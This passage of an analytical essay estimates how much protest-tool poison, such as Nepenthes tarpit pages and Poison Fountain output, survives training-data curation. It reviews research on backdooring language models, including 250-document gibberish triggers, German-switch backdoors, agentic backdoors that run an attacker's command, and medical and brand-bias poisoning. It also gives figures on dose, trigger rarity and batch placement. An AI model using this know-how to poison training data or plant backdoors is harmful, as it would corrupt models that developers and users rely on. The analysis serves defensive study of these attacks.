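FineWeb's pipeline kept 3 per cent of the Nepenthes pages in Common Crawl. At that rate, about 15 of the 495 would remain. The blogger's tarpit would contribute 38 of its 55 documents. Poison Fountain had only four text documents in the archive, too few to expect any to survive. By this rough count, a little over 50 of the nearly 5,000 stored documents would have entered a dataset built in FineWeb's way from those six crawls, and nearly all of them would be Markov-generated nonsense from two websites.

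The Red Sox page suggests that such estimates are reasonable. When the researchers searched FineWeb, it covered crawls up to June 2025. Of the three captured addresses, only Nepenthes had pages from that period, and Common Crawl had stored 53 of them across four crawls. The researchers searched two of these crawls, which held 36 of the pages and contributed more than 443 million documents to FineWeb. They found one match, the Red Sox page, and its timestamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second. At a survival rate of 3 per cent, they should have expected about one match.

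Poison from sources other than protest tools also gets past these filters. Zhang and colleagues tested material from three published attacks known to affect models, comparing every poisoned document with its clean original. The rates at which the pipelines kept poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. In one attack, which replaces an assistant's short refusals with fluent harmful answers, the poisoned text passed the Gopher rules slightly more often than the originals because the answers were longer.

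These survival rates do not measure harm to a model. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output they collected, and a surviving page of Markov text could easily have no detectable effect.

### What frontier developers disclose about their own curation

The four pipelines in the study are all public, and none belongs to a frontier developer. Frontier developers probably filter more strictly, but they publish much less about their methods than developers of smaller, open models do. Penedo and colleagues describe curation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets".

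Model-based filtering is the best documented practice. OpenAI used a classifier to select Common Crawl pages for GPT-3 in 2020, and Penedo and colleagues report that Meta used one for educational content in building Llama 3. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes an ensemble of quality classifiers. Developers of current frontier models probably filter at least as selectively. It is less clear whether greater selectivity helps, because a classifier that favors clear, instructive prose may keep a fluent falsehood and discard a clumsy but accurate page.

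A developer could instead have a language model read each page and look for errors. Zhang and colleagues tried this with six models. The best model's agreement with human readers about which documents were defective had a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the humans themselves. Some models flagged about the right number of documents but picked the wrong ones. The best model classified 80 per cent of the documents correctly, so such a filter could remove a good deal of Poison Fountain's output if the developer were willing to pay to run it and lose some good pages. None of the six was among the strongest models now available, and stronger ones would presumably do better. Li and colleagues had tested a related method, asking a model whether a page was helpful, and found that it selected worse training data than their classifier, which was much cheaper to run.

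Synthetic rewriting changes the text itself. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes using another language model, with five prompts, to rephrase web text in the second-highest quality tier, drawn from 110 crawls. This produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. A rewriting model might correct a scrambled sentence or an obvious error in poisoned text, or it might restate a false claim in better English and, with five prompts, do so several times. None of the four pipelines in Zhang's study includes rewriting, so there is no measurement of its effect on poison.

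Blocklists could stop the known sources with little effort. All three addresses with captured output had appeared in Reddit posts, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers watch for such disclosures. But a list containing Poison Fountain's address would miss the websites that forward crawlers to it. The public lists in FineWeb and *Olmo 3* don't solve this problem, since they match banned sites and words in addresses. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may well keep lists of known tarpits, but outsiders can't check.

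Developers license some training data directly from publishers and other companies. This data does not come from the open web, so it excludes protest websites. A larger licensed share leaves protesters a smaller part of the training data to influence, but the public documents do not establish what share of frontier training data is licensed.

The EU's AI Act was meant to make some of this clearer by requiring companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the duty began on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. The firm also notes that the template asks for less detail about licensed data. This makes it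 harder to work out how much of a model's training data came from the open web.

Developers were slow to comply. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, an analysis by the European think tank Open Future, examined the documents that accompanied GPT-5, Gemini 3 and new models from the French company Mistral in 2025. It found only short passages on training data, with far less detail than the template requires.

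More summaries have appeared since then. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports finding documents from Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, but only after a laborious search. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra among the models for which the lab could find no summary.

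People who look for these summaries disagree about which exist. Maynard compiled a dataset of them covering eleven models from seven providers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, and wrote that Anthropic and Mistral had not used the template. The Dublin lab found summaries from both companies. The two searches may have been done on different dates, or Maynard may have missed pages that the lab says it found by accident.

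A complete set of summaries would still answer few questions about poisoning. Maynard points out that the summaries give the size of the data only in broad bands, and that the template's design limits what each one can reveal. The size bands don't show how many pages a company's crawler took from a tarpit, what score a page needed to pass its filters, or whether anyone checked the surviving code by running it, all of which remain unknown for frontier models.

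## The poisoned share of a frontier corpus and its effect on general quality

In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored nearly 5,000 documents known to come from protest tools, and a little over 50 of them would have survived filtering like FineWeb's. Whether a given number of such documents could make a model worse at ordinary tasks depends partly on how much other text the model learns from.

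### How large recent training sets are

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the smaller of its two V4 models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports a total of 28.5 trillion, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 20 trillion for NVIDIA's largest open model.

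Other developers use less training data. The stages listed in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) add up to 13.2 trillion tokens before post-training. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion, and the stages in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) add up to about 8.2 trillion. The figures in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) for two fully open models add up to 11.2 trillion for SmolLM3 and 6.1 trillion for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.

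These totals are only roughly comparable. Motif 3's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can merge several words into one token, and the Motif 3 report estimates that other tokenizers would turn the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens. The totals also include repeats, so a page used three times in training counts three times.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish token counts for their current flagship models, and the EU summaries for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark give sizes only in broad bands. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a smaller model, lists the types of pretraining data, such as web documents, code and mathematics. The calculations below use 30 trillion tokens, which is close to the two largest published figures. The corpora of the leading American models could well be larger, which would make the poisoned shares smaller.

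Common Crawl's October 2026 release contains 2.16 billion pages. Most of a typical release is not new. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 0.7 billion of that month's 2.14 billion pages came from addresses the crawler had never visited before. The six releases from January to June total about 12.8 billion pages, so the 704 captures of protest text from addresses disclosed on Reddit were about one page in 18 million.

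### From published pages to a share of tokens

The poisoned share of tokens is

*M* × *c* × *k* × *t* ÷ *T*

where *M*, *c* and *k* are, as before, the pages published, the fraction stored (here by one developer's data source) and the fraction of those that curation keeps. The average surviving document has *t* tokens, and the corpus has *T*.

The table below assumes that *t* is 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. In all three scenarios, *c* is 10 per cent, as if ten crawlers shared the pages equally. The values of *k* come from the filtering tests. The low value is 1 per cent, which is about the share of all the tool output stored by Common Crawl that would survive FineWeb's filters. The middle value of 10 per cent lies between the rates at which FineWeb kept Nepenthes pages and Poison Fountain's text. The high value of 50 per cent is about the rate at which C4, the most lenient text pipeline,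 kept Poison Fountain's text.

| | Observed, Jan–June 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages published | unknown | 10,000 | 10 million | 10 billion |
| Documents stored | 4,917 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Documents surviving | 53 | 10 | 100,000 | 500 million |
| Poisoned tokens | 53,000 | 10,000 | 100 million | 500 billion |
| Share of 30 trillion tokens | 0.0000002% | 0.00000003% | 0.0003% | 1.7% |

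The observed share is about one token in 570 million. It covers only known addresses in one archive, so the true figure is certainly higher. But even if all 4,917 documents had survived, they would make up only 0.000016 per cent of the corpus. The observed count already exceeds the low scenario for a whole year, which suggests that scenario is too low.

The high scenario's poisoned share of 1.7 per cent is not negligible, but reaching it would require each of 100,000 websites to supply about 830 pages a month to a single crawler. The August release described by Paris and colleagues contains an average of about 65 pages from each of 33.1 million registered domains. The Nepenthes tarpit yielded about 85 captures a month, despite offering an endless supply of pages. If Common Crawl took 65 pages a month from each of the 100,000 websites and half of those pages survived, the poisoned share would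 fall to 0.13 per cent.

A less restricted crawler would collect much more. Facebook's crawler made 30 million requests to the Nepenthes developer's website. If each request had returned a different Nepenthes page, the company had stored them all and 6 per cent had survived filtering, that website alone would have contributed 1.8 million documents, or 0.006 per cent of a corpus of 30 trillion tokens. This is nearly 20 times the share in the middle scenario. Limiting the number of pages taken from each website is therefore a simple and effective protection against tarpits.

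Reversing the calculation gives the number of poisoned documents needed to reach a given share of the corpus. The last column uses the middle scenario's rates, under which 1% of published pages end up in the training set.

| Share of corpus | Poisoned tokens | Surviving documents | Published pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 300 million | 300,000 | 30 million |
| 0.1% | 30 billion | 30 million | 3 billion |
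| 1% | 300 billion | 300 million | 30 billion |

At these rates, protesters would have to publish more pages than Common Crawl releases in a year to make up 1 per cent of the corpus. The middle scenario's 10 million pages would make up less than 0.001 per cent. Smaller corpora are easier to affect. About 60,000 surviving documents would make up 0.001 per cent of Olmo 3's 6.1 trillion tokens.

Someone could also put text on other people's websites, for example in comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such text would reach a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting pages passed the filters used for Olmo 3's data. Multiplying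 these rates suggests that planted comments could reach the training set through about 0.13 per cent of pages.

The researchers point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl's documents is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent of Olmo 3's data. The comparison is a little misleading, because reaching 0.13 per cent would require an attempt on every page in the crawl. The 0.13 per cent figure also counts documents rather than tokens. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so if pages averaged 1,000 tokens, the comments would make up less than 0.007 per cent of the crawl's text.

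### Why an average share can mislead

A model trains on some parts of its corpus more often than others. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA gives higher-quality datasets proportionally greater weight. For the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, filtered and synthetic web-crawl text makes up about 49 per cent of the first 15 trillion training tokens and 38 per cent of the last five trillion, or about 46 per cent overall. Poison that makes up 1 per cent of the crawl text would therefore be just under half a per cent of what the model trains on.

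A training run may not use all of its planned corpus. A.X K2's developers prepared about eight trillion tokens for the first stage but stopped after 6.4 trillion. Motif 3's developers varied the data mixture more than most, adjusting it at every training step. A page's influence in such a run depends partly on when it appears.

The order of training data matters because developers often train on their best data last. Text used near the end has less later training to overwrite its effects, but each adjustment to the model is also smaller by then. During the last five trillion tokens of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training, NVIDIA reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a hundredth of its peak.

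NVIDIA's tests on a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, show that data added late in training can have a large effect. Adding fact-seeking questions generated from Wikipedia articles to the last 100 billion tokens of training raised accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 40.2 to 50.2 per cent. In another test, NVIDIA took a version of the model already trained on 14.9 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more. Including legal datasets in this extra training raised its average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7 per cent. The extra tokens were less than 1 per cent of the model's training, and the legal data was only part of them.

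These tests show that a dataset's share of the corpus can be a poor measure of its effect on a model's scores in a particular subject. They don't show that poison would lower scores by ten points, because the added questions were numerous, well made and similar in form to the tests.

Most protest text is unlikely to get into the last stages of training. The second phase of *Nemotron 3 Nano*'s training relies mainly on high-quality datasets such as Wikipedia, while ZAYA1-8B's training shifts towards code, mathematics, reasoning and instructions. DeepSeek removes web pages that look auto-generated or templated, out of concern that they could make its models worse. This filter targets the kind of page that a tarpit produces, although DeepSeek doesn't say how well it works.

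Faulty code is the most likely exception, because developers tend to give code more weight later in training. NVIDIA added 173 billion tokens of new GitHub code for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A campaign that got 1.73 million faulty files of 1,000 tokens each into that collection would poison 1 per cent of the new code but less than 0.01 per cent of the whole corpus. For the model's programming ability, the relevant share is probably closer to 1 per cent. Slopinator already uploads Poison Fountain's code to GitHub, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many files it has uploaded.

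Synthetic rewriting can also change the dose after filtering. The pipelines that Zhang and colleagues rebuilt leave this step out, but Graf and colleagues tested it on several kinds of planted text. Rewriting removed the signal from nonsense strings and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of false or biased claims. NVIDIA rephrased part of its crawl data using five prompts per page. If each prompt preserved a claim at that rate, one poisoned page would produce about three more poisoned pages on average.

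In distillation, a model learns from another model's predictions. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on the 256 highest-scoring next tokens that the larger Muse Spark predicted at each point in the text. If a page gives the wrong radius for the Earth, Muse Spark's prediction will still reflect the correct pages it has learned from, so the wrong figure should have less influence on Muse Glimmer. Muse Glimmer would still learn any error that Muse Spark had already learned.

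### How much poison lowers general quality

The damage from poisoning, as measured by the training penalty, has an upper limit. Suppose poison makes up a fraction *ε* of the text that follows a given context, and a model matches the frequencies in its data exactly. The model then gives the correct next token at least (1 − *ε*) times the probability it would have given after clean training, so the average penalty on clean text can rise by no more than −log(1 − *ε*).

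If the poison is spread evenly over all contexts, *ε* is its share of the corpus. The penalty would then rise by at most 0.000003 in the middle scenario, and by at most 0.01 if the share were 1 per cent. Both increases are small compared with the penalty of 0.7 that a model incurs when it gives the right token a probability of one half. The formula is only a guide, because real models don't match their data exactly and may generalise from faulty examples. It also ignores the training data that the poison displaces, but losing 1 per cent of 30 trillion tokens would hardly matter.

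Experiments with random noise point the same way. In *Do We Really Have to Filter Out Random Noise in Pre-training Data for Language Models?*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) mixed meaningless tokens into pretraining data and trained models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The damage to the models grew proportionally much less than the share of noise. The experiment directly tests general degradation, and its noise is closer to tarpit text than anything else in this literature. However, random tokens may be less harmful than fluent errors because a model can easily learn to tell them apart from normal text.

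Low-quality human writing can seriously damage a model, but at far higher doses. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on posts from X, formerly Twitter. In one version of the experiment, "junk" meant short, very popular posts. As junk rose from 0 to 100 per cent of the mix, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 74.9 to 57.2 per cent, and the score on a test of finding common words in long inputs fell from 84.4 to 52.3. These results also measure general degradation, but protesters cannot make a developer finish pretraining on their material alone, and the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a 1 per cent dose, let alone 0.0003 per cent.

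The same problem arises with model collapse, the deterioration that DeepSeek's filter is meant to prevent. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of a small language model, each on text written by the one before. Later generations became steadily worse, but keeping a tenth of the original human text in each round greatly reduced the damage. The experiment replaced nearly all of the human-written text, whereas a tarpit adds a little machine-made text to a large human-written corpus.

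The published evidence of general degradation comes from doses far higher than protesters are close to reaching. None of these experiments used output from Poison Fountain, whose faulty programs are more plausible than noise and more consistently wrong than popular posts. The same amount of it might therefore do more damage, which is a reason to test it at realistic doses. But it would have to be thousands of times more harmful per token than the materials in these experiments to matter at the middle scenario's share.

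### Small doses and errors on one topic

The results are very different when researchers aim the poison at one subject. The best-known example is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine by Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025). They replaced a small part of The Pile, a public training set, with articles containing medical misinformation written by a language model. They then trained models from scratch on the altered data and had clinicians check the output for harmful statements.

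In one experiment, researchers trained a model with four billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. A million of those tokens, or 0.001 per cent, came from 2,000 articles with false claims about vaccines. The poisoned model produced 4.8 per cent more harmful content than a clean one. The increase is modest, but the poisoned share was tiny, and the rest of the training set contained plenty of accurate text about vaccines.

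The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the benchmarks that researchers commonly use for medical language models. The study is therefore evidence of targeted corruption and, if anything, against general degradation at these doses. News reports and protesters who cite "0.001 per cent" as the amount needed to ruin a model overlook the unchanged benchmark scores.

At the study's dose of 0.001 per cent, a corpus of 30 trillion tokens would need 300 million poisoned tokens, or 600,000 articles of the length used in the study. All of them would have to survive curation and make false claims about vaccines. The middle scenario has only a sixth as many surviving documents, and each is about something different. If the effect depends on the number of articles rather than their share of the corpus, far fewer would be needed.

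Graf and colleagues tested a milder kind of planted belief. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus, and mixed them into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They scored each model by the percentage of new comparisons in which it assigned the favoured brand a higher probability than the rival. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

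The largest clean model scored 52.5 per cent. The score rose to 63.7 with 0.001 per cent of tokens poisoned and to 71.2 with 0.01 per cent, but barely changed at 0.1 per cent, reaching 71.5. Post-training on clean data then reduced the largest model's shift to about three percentage points or less at every poisoned share. The researchers did not measure general ability, so the results don't show whether the models became worse at anything else.

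Their dose was also unusually concentrated, because each model was trained repeatedly on the same 40 question-and-answer pairs. If each pair was roughly 50 tokens long, the largest model would have been trained on each one about 260 times even at the lowest dose. Poison Fountain's documents are nearly all different, so training on the same number of tokens from them would repeat any one error far less often.

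### How far dilution protects a model

Sceptics of protest poisoning often argue that the poison makes up too little of the training data to matter. This argument is strong for general degradation. The observed share is less than a millionth of 1 per cent, the middle scenario is far below 0.001 per cent, and the experiments in which general ability clearly fell used doses thousands of times higher. To get close to 1 per cent, protesters would need an enormous number of websites, a crawler that takes an unusual number of pages from each, and a curation pipeline that keeps about half of those pages. A developer might also notice a billion poisoned pages, if only because of the cost of storing them.

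The argument is much weaker for subjects that few pages cover, because the relevant *ε* is then the poisoned share of the text on that subject. Suppose three accurate pages give a small museum's opening hours and 30 false pages give different ones. The false pages are a negligible part of a frontier corpus but 91 per cent of the evidence about the hours. The limit on the extra penalty rises from almost zero to 2.4, and a model that learned from these pages would usually get the hours wrong.

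Some efforts to improve models make such pages more likely to survive. Zhipu AI uses a "World Knowledge" classifier, trained with the help of Wikipedia entries, to recover useful information about less common subjects from medium- or low-quality web text. As far as the *GLM-5* report shows, the classifier doesn't check the information against another source, so it might keep a confident false page about an obscure town as readily as an accurate one. The company also trains classifiers to improve its selection of code in less common programming languages, such as Scala and Lua, where there are fewer correct examples to offset a faulty one than in Python.

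Graf and colleagues make a similar point about human languages. When a language has few web pages, poisoners can more easily fill a large part of its available text, so developers of models for that language face a greater risk. English made up 73 per cent of A.X K2's training mixture in the first stage and 90 per cent in the last, which left at most 10 per cent of the final stage for all other languages combined.

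Protesters would still need to agree on what to say. Poison Fountain's errors are scattered over so many subjects that most will appear only once. Zhang and colleagues found one sample about a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a nonexistent team. There are no accurate pages about the team to outweigh this claim, but hardly anyone will ask a chatbot about it either. To do damage, an error has to concern something users ask about, and a model usually has to be trained on it more than once to learn it.

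When the poison repeats itself, adding clean text on other subjects may offer less protection than the drop-in-the-ocean argument assumes. Graf and colleagues trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the smallest saw 2.6 billion tokens and the largest 52 billion. A share of 0.01 per cent gave the smallest model 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted its score by 9.5 percentage points. A share of 0.001 per cent gave the largest model 520,000 poisoned tokens and shifted its score by 11.2 points, so the effect was no smaller even though the poison was ten times more diluted. This comparison can't settle whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share matters more, because the largest model received twice as many and larger models may learn more from each example.

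## The finding that about 250 documents can implant a behaviour

Before October 2025, researchers who studied poisoned pretraining generally described the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. For example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted backdoors by controlling 0.1 per cent of the data in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025). If an attack's success depends on that percentage, larger models are safer, because they are trained on more data and an attacker has to publish more to reach the same share.

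In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that this reasoning fails for at least one simple backdoor, which they planted in models of very different sizes with the same 250 documents. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford. Poison Fountain cites their research as evidence that its method works.

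### The main experiment

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio earlier research recommended for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. At this ratio, the training sets ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and double those amounts, so the smallest training set had 6 billion tokens.

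They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They tested these three amounts on eight combinations of model and training set, for 24 configurations. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour, borrowed from Zhang, Rando and colleagues, was to write gibberish after a short keyword. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the keyword and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. In its account of the study, Anthropic suggests that someone could put the keyword on a website to make a model unusable whenever it retrieved a page from that site. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it as soon as pretraining ended. Many other behaviours, such as writing insecure code, are hard to measure until a model has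 had further training.

To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 clean excerpts to continue, with and without the keyword at the end. They compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is high for gibberish, and counted an average increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The average doesn't show how many of the 300 continuations with the keyword were gibberish, as an attack success rate would.

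The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The table gives the approximate increases at the end of training, read from Anthropic's chart.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens from 250 documents | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
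| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

If the poisoned share of the training data had determined the result, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest, but the same 250 documents affected the largest model more strongly. With 500 documents, all four models showed increases between about 355 and 460, so doubling the number of documents made the models more alike without consistently strengthening the effect.

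The team tested totals of 100 and 250 but nothing in between, so 250 is not a precise threshold. Anthropic's charts give a better idea of the threshold because they track each model during training. The smallest model's perplexity began to rise steeply after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and that of the two largest models after only about 100 to 125. In the two smaller models, halving or doubling the clean text had little effect on when the rise began. Without the keyword, all the models continued to write normally.

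### Why more clean text does so little

Clean text competes with the poison only where it contains the trigger. Suppose a training set has *P* poisoned documents containing the trigger and *N* clean documents, of which a fraction *r* also contain it. The poisoned share of the relevant evidence is then

*P* ÷ (*P* + *rN*)

and if *r* is close to zero, increasing *N* hardly changes the result.

Soon after the study came out, a commenter in meetpateltech's Hacker News thread *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* suggested that the size of the training set shouldn't matter if the trigger is very rare in it. Suppose the trigger is an invented keyword that appears in one clean document per billion. If 250 poisoned documents are mixed with a billion clean ones, they make up 99.6 per cent of the evidence about what follows the keyword, and with ten billion clean documents they still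 make up 96 per cent. If the trigger is instead the word "inflation", and it appears in one clean document per thousand, the poisoned documents make up only 0.025 per cent of the evidence with a billion clean documents and 0.0025 per cent with ten billion.

That explanation doesn't show why the model retains the planted association. Every training step adjusts parameters that serve many purposes, so thousands of steps on clean text could gradually erase the association before the next poisoned document arrives. In the smallest model's standard training set, a poisoned document appeared about once every 48 million tokens. In the largest model's, one appeared about once every billion tokens, and the model still learned the behaviour.

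Souly and colleagues note that larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may have made up for the longer gaps. The main comparison can't separate the effects of model size and training data because both grew together. The runs that changed the amount of clean text for a model of fixed size covered only a fourfold range. The "near-constant" number of poisoned documents needed could therefore result from two opposing effects that happen to balance when developers train at 20 tokens per parameter.

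### Other behaviours, and how the poison is spread

Training models from scratch is expensive, so for a second set of experiments Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published copy saved halfway through its training. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, and the team varied the poisoned share of examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack success rate again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and very little on how many clean ones came between them.

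The amount of clean text before the poison made little difference either. The researchers took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches and trained each one on batches made up entirely of poison. After four of these batches at the same learning rate, all three copies had learned the behaviour well.

Poison was less efficient when it was concentrated in fewer batches. Four full batches contain 4,096 poisoned examples, compared with the 250 documents in the main experiment, although the behaviours differ, so this isn't a clean comparison. Within the Pythia experiments, batches with more poison also required more poisoned examples in total. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poison. This makes sense because the training program combines all the examples in a batch into a single adjustment,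 so a thousand examples teaching the same thing at once have less effect than a thousand separate adjustments. Poisoned web pages would normally be scattered thinly through a corpus, which is the more efficient arrangement.

Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. Its success rates were close to 100 per cent before the researchers trained for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. How quickly the rates fell depended on how the researchers had originally mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them.

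They also tested fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small dataset. Protesters can't normally reach this data, but the experiments are useful because the amount of clean data varied much more. In one, they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In another, they planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

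The researchers fitted formulas to these results. In both fine-tuning cases, the required number of poisoned examples grows extremely slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By my calculation from the formulas, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required number by about three for Llama and five for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well.

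Other training choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, reducing GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first, fine-tuning the Llama model on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore roughly constant only for a given behaviour, training method and arrangement of the data.

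### From 260 billion tokens to a frontier corpus

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. They would make up about 0.000003 per cent of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and about half that share of a corpus of 30 trillion.

No experiment has tested whether 250 documents would still work in a training set of 15 trillion tokens. The largest training set in the study was about one fifty-eighth of that size, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern will hold as models grow.

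If the number of poisoned documents required stays constant as the corpus grows, it is about 250. If it instead grew in proportion to the corpus beyond 260 billion tokens, it would reach about 14,400 at 15 trillion tokens and 28,800 at 30 trillion. Even 28,800 is less than a third of the 100,000 poisoned documents that survive curation in the middle scenario for protest pages. So under either assumption, the size of the corpus would be weak protection against a simple backdoor with one rare trigger.

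The truth could be worse for the attacker than either of these. With 250 documents in 15 trillion tokens, the average gap between them would be 60 billion tokens, and the German backdoor was weakening within 3.6 billion tokens of clean training, though in that experiment the poison had stopped altogether. Developers also train many models on far more tokens per parameter than the study did. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 received about 870, while no model in the main experiment received more than about 40. If larger models resist forgetting because of their size, a small model with a huge training set might not. However, the two largest models in the study learned the behaviour from slightly fewer documents than the smallest, and frontier models are larger still.

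The 250 documents also have to reach the training set. In the middle scenario, where 1 per cent of published pages do, an attacker would need to publish about 25,000. Souly and colleagues inserted their documents directly and did not test whether they would get through a crawler and filters. A pipeline that rewrites web text might well remove this backdoor, since rewriting removed the signal from nonsense strings in tests by Graf and colleagues. Anthropic defended publishing the study on the grounds that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting material into a training set, so learning that they need fewer documents helps them less than it might seem.

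### Harder behaviours

Writing gibberish is about the easiest thing to teach a model, because almost any output will do. Anthropic says the result may not hold for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier work had found harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* treats whether more sophisticated attacks need more poisoned data as a central question for the field.

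Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the 250-document study, report the most relevant later experiment in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to run an attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared.

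In most runs, the team poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training data, or about 500,000 short documents. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. By this generous measure, the largest agent's success rate was 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string and 92.7 per cent when it was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name. So rarity alone doesn't make a trigger effective, at least for a behaviour like this one.

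Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses with the rare string in the largest model. With 2,500 documents, the agent ran the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, and never without the trigger. This effect was far weaker than in Souly and colleagues' study, which used a tenth as many documents, although those documents were much longer and the total number of poisoned tokens was similar. The result comes from one run, and a dose 20 times larger produced a rate of only 0.8 per cent, so random variation clearly plays a large part. Hu and colleagues also measured success after post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues measured their main results before it. The weak effect could mean that the behaviour is harder to learn, that later training removed much of it, or both.

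The new study is better evidence on the effect of model size, because every model received the same clean text and the same amount of poison. At the 0.1 per cent dose, the success rate with the rare string rose from 2.1 per cent in the smallest model to 4.0 and then 10.5 per cent in the larger ones. This supports the idea that larger models learn more from the same poison. But none of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, so the results are little help in estimating how many documents a frontier model would need.

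### How the press and Poison Fountain use the finding

According to the essay on SoylentNews, 250 documents could compromise the outputs of models of any size. The largest models in the study had 13 billion parameters, so "any size" is an extrapolation. "Compromise the outputs" also makes the fault sound general because it leaves out the trigger keyword. A user who never typed it would have noticed nothing wrong.

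The first exaggeration came from the researchers, not journalists. The study's abstract says that poisoning needs a near-constant number of documents regardless of dataset size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025), a summary by two of the researchers, makes the claim "regardless of model size or training data volume". The Hacker News thread linking to Anthropic's announcement has "LLMs of any size" in its title. The summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is more careful and refers to "every model we tested".

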